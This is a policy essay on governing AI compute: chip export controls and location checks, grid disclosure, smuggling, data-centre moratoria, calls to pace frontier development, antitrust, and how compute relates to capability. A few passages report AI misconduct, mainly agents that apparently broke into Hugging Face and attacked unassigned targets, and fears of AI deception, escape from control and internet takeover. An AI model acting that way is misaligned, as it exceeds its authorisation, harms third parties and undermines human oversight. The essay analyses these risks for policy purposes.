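A government that controls chip exports can also license data centres abroad, since operators can't open AI data centres without chips. The Biden administration tried this in January 2025 with its AI diffusion rule. BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls* explains that the rule extended licensing for advanced chips worldwide and created separate routes to approval for certain countries and data centres. The rule also added controls on the weights (the trained parameters) of some closed models.

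On 13 May 2025, two days before the main duties took effect, the Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the department instead issued guidance on the diversion of chips and their use in AI training. The Trump administration later drafted a replacement but withdrew it in March 2026. Freifeld (2026) reported that the department had called Biden's framework "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", yet people familiar with the new draft thought it looked burdensome too. Part of the burden is inherent in worldwide licensing, because officials have to examine many harmless buyers in friendly countries to catch a few risky ones.

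Public land offers a simpler way to set conditions, because a government can write them into a lease. In January 2025, Biden signed an order to promote AI data centres on federal sites (AGORA, *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, 2025). He also promised some of the new capacity to small businesses and startups (Biden, *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*, 2025). The Trump administration has since revoked that order, but its own permitting order also offers federal land. A later administration could make safety tests or disclosure a condition of new leases, although companies that disliked the terms could build on private land.

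### What electricity regulators could ask

Most large data centres need a grid connection, which gives the government influence over them regardless of who owns the land. One proposal would have energy regulators require disclosures from the owners of very large sites before they connect. Owners would name the site's operator and main customers, say whether they will train or run frontier models, and list the countries from which people can use the computers. Owners would also describe the site's backup power and emergency shutdown procedures.

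Independent auditors would check the answers, and the owner would update them when the customers or the type of work changed. An owner who refused could lose the site's place in the connection queue, the right to expand or a favourable electricity rate. Without such penalties, owners would have little reason to answer fully.

Power companies already ask some customers what their computers are for. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has special terms for cryptocurrency mining that uses at least 50 kilowatts. If a customer states another purpose and the utility discovers within five years of connection that they are mining, it can apply different charges. In the EU, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power must report their energy performance every year. Neither scheme concerns AI safety, but the proposal would add questions to a familiar process. NERC already wants to know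 whether sites do training or inference.

Critics can fairly object that electricity regulators know nothing about dangerous models. Supporters reply that the regulators would not have to judge the models. Utilities commonly wait for a building or electrical inspector's approval before they switch on a supply, and they don't repeat the inspection. Similarly, a grid company could wait for an AI authority to confirm that a data centre's owner had answered the authority's questions.

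This reply is more convincing in Europe, where the AI Office already regulates the developers of powerful models. No US agency has comparable powers, so American grid companies might collect information that nobody could act on. The information would still show officials where frontier models run and which hospitals or banks share the same computers, which they would need to know in an emergency.

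Disclosure would miss campuses that generate all their own power. An owner might also describe frontier training as ordinary cloud computing, or might not know what its tenants run. Cutting grid power to a site that broke the rules would not necessarily stop it, because large data centres have backup generators.

### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relies on *MIT Technology Review*, lists three methods in the bill: facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips.

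Timing signals is the strictest way to check a chip's location. In a common design, a trusted server sends the chip a coded question and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer comes back in four milliseconds, the signal has made a round trip of at most 800 kilometres, so the chip must be within 400 kilometres of the server. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of location, because a congested network can also cause delay. Repeated slow answers or failures to answer would still give officials a reason to inspect the site.

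The industry disputes whether this would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

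Some of the bill's supporters also have a commercial interest in it. Three companies that endorsed it, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, develop location technology, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), which cites NBC. A trial on a few thousand exported chips would provide better evidence than either side's assurances.

Location checks would work best alongside a register of sales. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international register in which chip makers, sellers and resellers record every transfer of an advanced AI chip, and auditors look for missing chips. Secret production is unlikely to undermine the register because very few factories can make such chips. But neither tool shows who is using a chip over the internet.

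The paper also discusses chips that would stop working unless a regulator renewed a digital licence. This would give governments much stronger control, but at considerable risk, because an attacker or an AI system that had escaped human control might use the same mechanism to shut down computers that people depend on. Sastry and colleagues therefore consider it only for cases where the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

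### Smuggling and remote access

Under export controls, a seller must get a licence from the Commerce Department before sending certain chips to restricted countries or buyers. The department can refuse a sale, but after an approved sale it must rely on the buyer's honesty and its own investigations. Evidence from 2026 shows that people have found ways around the controls.

On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time Huang had acknowledged that advanced Nvidia chips had been smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with export controls.

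The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, described three ways around the rules: direct smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and remote access. He cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Location checks might expose the first two but would not stop a Chinese company from renting a chip that stays in another country.

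In March, prosecutors charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik. If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, that sum would buy about 62,500 chips. If those chips performed like H100s and ran at 40% of their theoretical speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under seven weeks. These are allegations and the price is an assumption, but on these figures a single smuggling operation could supply enough hardware to train a frontier-scale model.

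The controls are still useful. China has received only about a tenth of the AI compute sold since 2022, and smugglers have to pay more and do without the manufacturer's support. Export controls seem much better at limiting how much compute a country has than at preventing any one developer from training a large model.

### The chip-security bills

Congress is close to tightening the controls through the annual defence bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the AI Overwatch Act would stop American companies from selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, or equivalents, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The government currently allows some sales of the older H200 case by case. The Match Act would restrict chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act would add the location checks.

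Senator Jim Banks secured a place for the AI Overwatch Act in the Senate's defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). China's government condemned the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Scott endorsed them on the day of Huang's hearing, removing the last major obstacle to including them in the final bill.

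The House's text, published by 8 December, contains all three. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so their prospects are good, but they are not yet law. Even if they pass, they will not restore the domestic cluster register, because they are meant to keep chips from foreign rivals. An American developer could still build the world's largest cluster without reporting it to the Commerce Department.

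### Surveillance and state power

People use computers for almost everything, so a government that monitored computing in general could learn a great deal about their private lives. Sastry and colleagues would limit this risk by covering only specialised AI chips in large data centres. They estimate that these made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022. Officials could also ask for totals, such as chip-hours, rather than customers' data.

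Trade secrets are harder to protect. A list of every developer's clusters and plans would be very useful to competitors and foreign spies, and a leak could help others copy the most dangerous models. The 2024 proposal included a commitment to keep companies' reports confidential, but legal protection does not prevent hacking. Regulators could reduce the damage from a leak by collecting only what they need and limiting who can see it.

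Control over compute could also give a government too much power. Officials might deny chips to political opponents, or large companies might persuade them to refuse licences to competitors. Sastry and colleagues recommend limits written into law, appeals to the courts, internal watchdogs and a review of the rules at least once a year. They would reserve controls on compute for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards.

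The risk of abuse differs greatly between the tools. A register only lets officials see large clusters, whereas a licence or a remote switch lets them stop the work. It makes sense to start with registers and customer checks, and to require much stronger evidence of danger before adding powers to deny or disable compute. Private hyperscalers already have considerable power of this kind, since they can refuse customers without a public process.

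### Relocation and training across many sites

Companies may respond to strict rules in one country by building in another. Epoch AI's data include a site at Nusajaya, Malaysia, with the equivalent of 280,000 H100s in April 2026, nearly three times the old US reporting threshold. OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates is due to reach the equivalent of two million by the start of 2028. These sites show that companies could build at this scale abroad, though not that any company moved to escape regulation.

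Supporters answer that a company can move its data centre more easily than it can change its chip supply. The United States and its allies could attach the same reporting duties to chips wherever buyers install them. This would work best with buyers who want the most advanced chips and worst with developers who can use Huawei's. It would also need cooperation from the countries that host the sites. The diffusion rule's short life suggests that Washington would struggle to maintain a worldwide scheme alone.

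Developers might also split a training run across many smaller sites. Regulators could respond by counting all the chips that work on the same model, wherever they are, and by requiring cloud providers to report each customer's combined use. These rules would cover a large company with linked campuses but would not reliably catch a group that joined thousands of gaming chips over the internet. Slow connections would put such a group at a disadvantage, though.

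Better algorithms pose a longer-term problem because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability each year. Sastry and colleagues accept that this will gradually weaken the controls. They expect the most capable models to still need the largest clusters, so regulators could find the first developers to reach a dangerous ability. Regulators could miss some of those who reach it later with fewer chips. In hacking, downloadable models have followed the leading closed ones within months. Sastry and colleagues want society to use such intervals, and the computing power it still controls, to build defences against models it cannot regulate.

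## The case for slowing the expansion

Supporters of a slowdown doubt that rules for power grids, developers or chips will be ready in time at the present pace of expansion. They want the expansion to wait for the rules, but they disagree about what to delay. Many people who live near proposed sites want fewer data centres, while many AI researchers want model capabilities to advance more slowly because they fear losing control of the models.

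Politicians sometimes treat pausing data-centre construction and pausing AI development as the same request. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop data-centre construction. Sanders's office called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill would not stop anyone from training a model in an existing data centre.

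### Building and training can slow separately

If all construction stopped tomorrow, developers could keep training stronger models for some time. Colossus 2's projected 1.1 million H100 equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than three days at 40% of their theoretical speed. A developer that ran short could move chips from serving customers to training. Owners could also keep replacing old chips unless the freeze covered equipment as well as buildings. Leading chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, so a site that replaced two-year-old chips could nearly double its computing capacity without using more power.

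Training can also slow while construction continues. Amodei's legislative plan would make developers wait before using a new model to build the next one, but they could use their chips to serve customers in the meantime.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed slower development of frontier models on 12 September. By 2 October, the company had joined the investors Blackstone and SoftBank in forming a lobby group to stop states from blocking data centres. These positions are compatible because OpenAI could train new models more slowly and still need more computers to serve its customers.

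Over several years, data center construction and AI training are harder to separate, since the largest training runs need ever larger clusters. But a construction freeze is a slow and imprecise way to control training, and limiting training does little to address a town's concerns about its water.

### Local and state moratoria

A moratorium is a temporary ban, in this case on approving or building data centres. Hunter (2026) reports in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* that a research group affiliated with the University of Virginia had reviewed more than 300 local moratoria in force across 45 states by early November. Local governments passed 196 between June and August, more than in the first five months of the year. The group found only 28 from September. The most common length is one year, and local governments often say they need the time to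 write rules on zoning, water and energy.

In the November elections, voters went further and backed restrictions or bans in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, four communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts and five others banned all data centres. Some of the votes in other states were only advisory. Such measures are also most likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the results do not represent the whole country. A Bowling Green State University poll is better evidence of wide support, at least in Ohio, where 71% of respondents favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

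*New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that fourteen state legislatures had considered restrictions by July. The table compares the federal bill with the two state measures that came closest to a general freeze.

| Measure | Sites covered | What it stops | When it ends | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine's LD 307 | Over 20 MW | Permits | November 2027 | Vetoed in April 2026 |
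| New York's Executive Order 62 | 50 MW or more | Discretionary state environmental permits | When the state finishes an environmental study | In force since 14 July 2026 |
| Federal moratorium bill | Sites that run AI at scale, and some others over 20 MW | Construction and upgrades | When Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and data centres | Introduced |

Maine's governor, Janet Mills, said the freeze would hurt a part of the state that needed an economic boost (Bloomberg Government, *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). She still wanted the state to study the effects of large data centres "without delay", and she signed a separate law that excludes them from business tax incentives (Maine Governor's Office, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*). The chair of the legislature's energy committee replied that the veto might protect one proposed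 project, in the town of Jay, but put every electricity customer at risk (Bloomberg Government, *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*).

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, expects the state's study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline (Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026)). The study will cover the grid, water, air quality and the communities that host data centres. Nearly 12 gigawatts of demand was waiting for a grid connection in New York in May, and more than 8 of them had joined the queue in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). The order does not affect local permits or projects whose state applications were already complete. It also exempts sites used mainly for research, education, medical care or manufacturing (MeriTalk SLG's *New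 York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*).

The best argument for a short moratorium is that a data centre may stand for decades and is much easier to change before it is built. A site that waited for NERC's ride-through rules, for example, could install suitable equipment from the start. But the wait is useful only if officials use the time. New York has tied its pause to a particular study, while a small town without specialist staff may finish a year-long pause with no better rules than before.

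### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* is much stricter than New York's order. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, whatever its size. It also covers sites over 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to one rack. Construction could not "commence or proceed", so owners would have to pause work on half-built sites. The Act would also ban upgrades, so owners could not increase computing capacity by installing better chips.

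The moratorium would continue until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and met several conditions:

- The federal government would approve AI products before their release.
- Workers would share in the economic gains, and policies would prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centres would not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies.
- Affected communities could reject a site.
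- New sites would create union jobs.

Some of these conditions have little to do with safety, and a few would be very hard to meet. Almost any large building adds to greenhouse gas emissions, for instance. The safety condition also has a gap because approval before release would not cover a dangerous model that a developer used only internally.

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). When she and Sanders announced the bill in March, it already looked unlikely to advance in either chamber (WRTV, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

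### Digital sufficiency

Most moratoria assume that building will resume under better rules. In *Plateau That Never Comes*, Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) go further and call for governments to adopt "digital sufficiency", which puts the burden of proof on people who favour expansion. Builders would have to show that new data centres reduce the total strain on electricity, water, materials and public health, instead of moving it elsewhere or postponing it.

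The paper sets out five tests for a company's claim that its growth is sustainable:

1. **Metric:** Has total resource use fallen, or only the amount per query or per unit of computing?
2. **Boundary:** Does the claim cover the whole system, including chip manufacture, waste and effects on neighbours?
3. **Reinvestment:** Does the company use its savings to run more computers?
4. **Burden shifting:** Has the harm moved to another place, time or stage of production?
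5. **Governance:** Does any enforceable rule turn local savings into a lower total?

The industry's usual efficiency measure, power usage effectiveness, shows why the first and third tests matter. It is a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. If a site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment improves its ratio from 1.2 to 1.1, its total power falls from 120 to 110 megawatts. Adding just over 9 megawatts of computing equipment would cancel that saving. Gujral and colleagues examined sustainability reports from Google, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft, Meta and the data-centre company Equinix. All five emphasised efficiency and cleaner electricity, but none described a credible limit on total demand.

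ITIF wants regulators to wait for a concrete failure, which would put the burden of proof on those who want to slow the expansion. Its preferred measure, energy per unit of useful computing, can be used to find waste but not to tell whether total pollution is rising. Gujral and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument where the harm depends on the total.

Their burden of proof is still too strict for a general rule. A new hospital or railway also uses more resources, and governments approve it because they expect the benefits to justify that use. A requirement to reduce the total burden does not let them make that judgement. A regulator could keep the burden of proof on the builder but set a standard that a good project could meet. For example, the builder might have to show that the site would add enough new clean power to cover its own demand and would not strain the local water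 supply.

### The industry's response

Data-centre builders say that their projects bring jobs, investment and property tax. Maine's state chamber of commerce asked Mills to veto the moratorium. The tax argument is weaker where a state gives much of the money back. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, projects the cost of Texas's sales-tax exemption for data centres at close to $3.3 billion (cited in Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

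OpenAI, Blackstone and SoftBank have formed a lobby group, the American Infrastructure Alliance, whose first task is to stop states from blocking AI data centres, according to *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (Cawley, 2026). On 3 December President Trump signed a law that speeds up federal permits for infrastructure, but this may not help the alliance enough because, as Hunter points out, data centres typically don't need federal permits. The alliance will therefore have to win over state and local governments or persuade Congress to override them.

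### "Pacing the Frontier"

Calls for slower AI development come largely from people who build the models. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The number of signatories later reached 1,224.

The statement warns that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. Someone who thought the current pace was safe could sign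 it, so the signatures are stronger evidence of worry about the near future than of support for an immediate pause.

The signatories turned to the government because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which two people would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. Every developer might prefer all of them to move more carefully, but one that slowed down alone could lose customers and researchers to the others without making the world much safer.

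The US government had already shown that it could hold back a product. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). But delaying a release does not necessarily slow development, because the company may still be able to use the model to build the next one.

### What the laboratory leaders asked for

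In his September essay, Amodei called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly and gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had acted together against targets nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

The essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit resident evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it, but he did not ask them to stop training models.

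*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals replied within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development* (2026).

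Those who replied agreed more about direction than about speed. The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to immediately. Evaluators can check whether a company has kept a promise to slow down, but they do not slow it down themselves.

### Fixed limits and an international cap

Other proposals are more specific. An open letter in March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely. More than 50,000 people signed the letter, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

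Neither letter specified an amount of compute, but a cap would make a ban easier to define. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed that countries ban developing any system with more than an agreed amount of compute. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, drafted an agreement to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

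That ceiling is a tenth of the EU's threshold and well below what developers now use for their best models. Companies could keep running existing models, so the agreement would stop frontier training without closing most data centres. The agreement would be hard to enforce because a hundred H100s could exceed the limit in about nine and a half months, whereas Biden's register of large clusters began at around 100,000 chips. Inspectors would need much stricter versions of the chip registers and customer checks that supporters of compute governance propose.

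### Would building move elsewhere?

A local moratorium can benefit a county even if the company builds its data centre elsewhere, because much of the noise, water use and generator exhaust moves with the site. But the power plants that supply data centres cause most of the estimated health costs. If the company moves to a state with dirtier electricity, national harm could rise.

Moving projects within the United States may also become harder. Texas is an obvious destination, but its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, according to Ruddock. Texas has not adopted one, and her campaign position is weak evidence of what she will do as governor. Still, a company choosing a site in late 2026 cannot assume that a state that welcomes it now will continue to do so.

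The federal bill would ban exports of chips and related equipment for AI use to any country without comparable laws, in order to keep companies from moving abroad. Hardly any country could meet such broad conditions, so the ban would cut off most foreign buyers, including allies. It would effectively deter relocation while American chip designs dominate the market, but it would also give other countries a strong reason to develop replacements.

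### Stored-up progress

A pause in training might only postpone progress and then release it all at once. Record computing capacity at a single site has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If developers stopped training frontier models for a year while construction continued, the first run after the pause could use more than three times as much compute as the last one before it. Better algorithms would add to the jump. Safety researchers would have to understand a much stronger model without having studied any in between.

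The risk of a sudden jump in capability when training resumes is a good reason to lift a pause gradually, with a limit on how much each new model could exceed the last, but a weaker reason never to pause. The delayed model would be no more powerful than the one developers could have built by that date anyway, and researchers would have had an extra year to prepare. A construction freeze would also reduce the jump by limiting the hardware available when training resumed, although companies could stockpile chips unless the freeze stopped them from buying any.

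The value of the delay depends on how people use it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then could not deceive people or act independently in any serious way. Today's models can do both, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent the time on safety.

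### China

Amodei also accepts that if democracies slow down by themselves for longer than their lead over China, Chinese developers will overtake them. That limit is in tension with the year or two he would like, since China lags by only six or seven months in Epoch AI's hacking comparison. American companies' unreleased models may give them a longer lead, but outsiders can't measure it reliably.

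The hardware gap looks much bigger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

If Colossus 2 reached its projected size, Horinger, at 7% of that size, is equivalent to about 77,000 H100s. The largest American site passed 100,000 in September 2024, so Horinger is roughly two years behind by this measure. This is good evidence that Huawei has trouble matching American companies at the largest scale. However, the hacking comparison suggests that Chinese models are not two years behind, and a site of Horinger's size could still complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 38 days.

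One site is also weak evidence of China's total computing power, because Chinese developers can use several sites, rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. Epoch AI's national estimates, which give the United States about seven times as much AI compute as China, are better evidence of the gap. On those estimates, a one-year delay to some American data centres would probably not give China the lead in hardware. A long pause in American training would be riskier, because Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier with far less compute. Such a pause would need either China's agreement or much tighter control over its access to chips.

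### Antitrust law

Antitrust law may prevent American companies from slowing AI development together, even if they want to. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement on 12 September to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. The complaint also cites *Pacing the Frontier* as evidence that coordination began in July (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

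US antitrust law generally lets a company reduce its own output but forbids competitors from agreeing to reduce theirs. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, so they will have to show that the September posts amounted to an agreement. This may be difficult because praising a rival's essay is not the same as promising to act on it.

A detailed pact on training schedules would be much more exposed to antitrust challenge. A safety motive might not protect it, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding to protect public safety. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting safety work. That is true of measures a company takes alone, such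 as admitting evaluators, but not necessarily of a joint limit on training.

The lawsuit is therefore a stronger objection to a private agreement than to a slowdown required by law. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or for an antitrust exemption. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait before using a new model to build the next one, the companies could obey without any agreement among themselves.

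## Does more computing power mean more risk?

The five positions depend to different degrees on whether more computing power means more risk. Chip controls depend on it most, because they would burden a large industry for little gain if dangerous models needed few chips. Duties on developers depend on it less, since most proposals use compute only to decide who must test a model. A freeze on construction would spare a town noise and exhaust even if AI advanced just as fast, and grid rules for data centres are worth having whatever the computers run. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for patience could hold even if more computing power does mean more risk, because they already accept that methods improve fast and expect most harm to come only after adoption.

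This question needs separate answers for data centres and AI models. The harm from a data centre depends on its power use, location and design, while the harm from a model depends on its abilities, its safeguards and who can use it.

### Facilities

Megawatts are a better guide to a facility's effects than operations per second, and the ratio between the two changes as chips become more efficient. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 145 megawatts of IT power. If chips keep doing 40% more work per watt each year, a site built four years later could do nearly four times as much computation with the same power.

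The harm from a data center of a given size can vary several-fold with its location. A 100-megawatt site that runs at full power all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. That causes about 350,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, but about 44,000 tonnes on one that emits 0.05. A site in a dense cluster also adds more to the danger of a mass disconnection than the same site would on its own.

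Risk also depends on how facilities are designed. Most of the demand that dropped off the Virginia grid in July 2024 did so because equipment was set to disconnect after a certain number of voltage dips. With different settings, the same buildings might have stayed connected.

More computing power therefore brings more risk from facilities, because total electricity use is rising with it. But regulators can greatly reduce the harm from each megawatt without limiting computation, so the risk from facilities is a better argument for grid and pollution rules than for a cap on compute.

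### How training compute produces capability

For models, the evidence starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers measure its errors as loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 80% gives 0.22. Researchers average the loss over text the model has never seen, and also call this average log-perplexity.

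In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A and B are constants, and the fitted exponents α and β were about 0.34 and 0.28. E is the loss that would remain however large the model grew, because text is never fully predictable. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above E, if the developer divides the compute well between N and D. Halving that part of the loss takes roughly 90 times as much compute.

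More compute reliably improves prediction, though with steeply diminishing returns. Better prediction has gone along with better reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own figures for loss, a measure of prediction error, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026).

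But a model's loss doesn't predict which particular abilities it will have. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A regulator who learns of a very large training run can expect a more capable model, but can't tell from the run's size whether the model will be able to help design a pathogen.

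### Efficiency gains

Better training methods reduce the compute that a given capability requires. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. A developer could then reach it in a month with about 11,000 H100s instead of about 100,000.

Training efficiency is commonly assumed to triple each year, but a recent experiment found a slower rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a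 year.

Training those models took at most 10¹⁹ operations each, a ten-millionth of a 10²⁶ run, and the result may not hold for frontier models. Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering helps large models less, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also think the main value of better recipes was to make huge training runs possible at all, which a comparison of small runs can't measure. Their figure leaves out everything developers do to a model after pretraining.

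The rate may also be rising. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had access to Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. If efficiency had accelerated in the same proportion, it would grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, because doubling the speed of exponential improvement squares the yearly factor. METR's estimate covers improvements of every kind, not just efficiency, so the ninefold figure only illustrates how much an acceleration could matter.

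The table applies these three rates to a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today. The costs again assume $2 an hour for an H100, so the original run costs about $140 million.

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after two years | Rental cost then | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (Patel and Han's small models) | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | $39 million | 3.6 years |
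| 3 times (common assumption) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $15 million | 2.1 years |
| 9 times (illustration) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | $1.7 million | 1.0 year |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a fixed compute threshold will miss a growing share of the models with an ability it was meant to catch.

The leading developers benefit from better methods too. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, though it has little data on closed models since early 2025. If efficiency also tripled in a year, matching the new runs with the old methods would take 12 to 15 times the compute of the previous year's runs. This supports Sastry and colleagues' view that compute better predicts who will reach a new ability first than who will reach it later.

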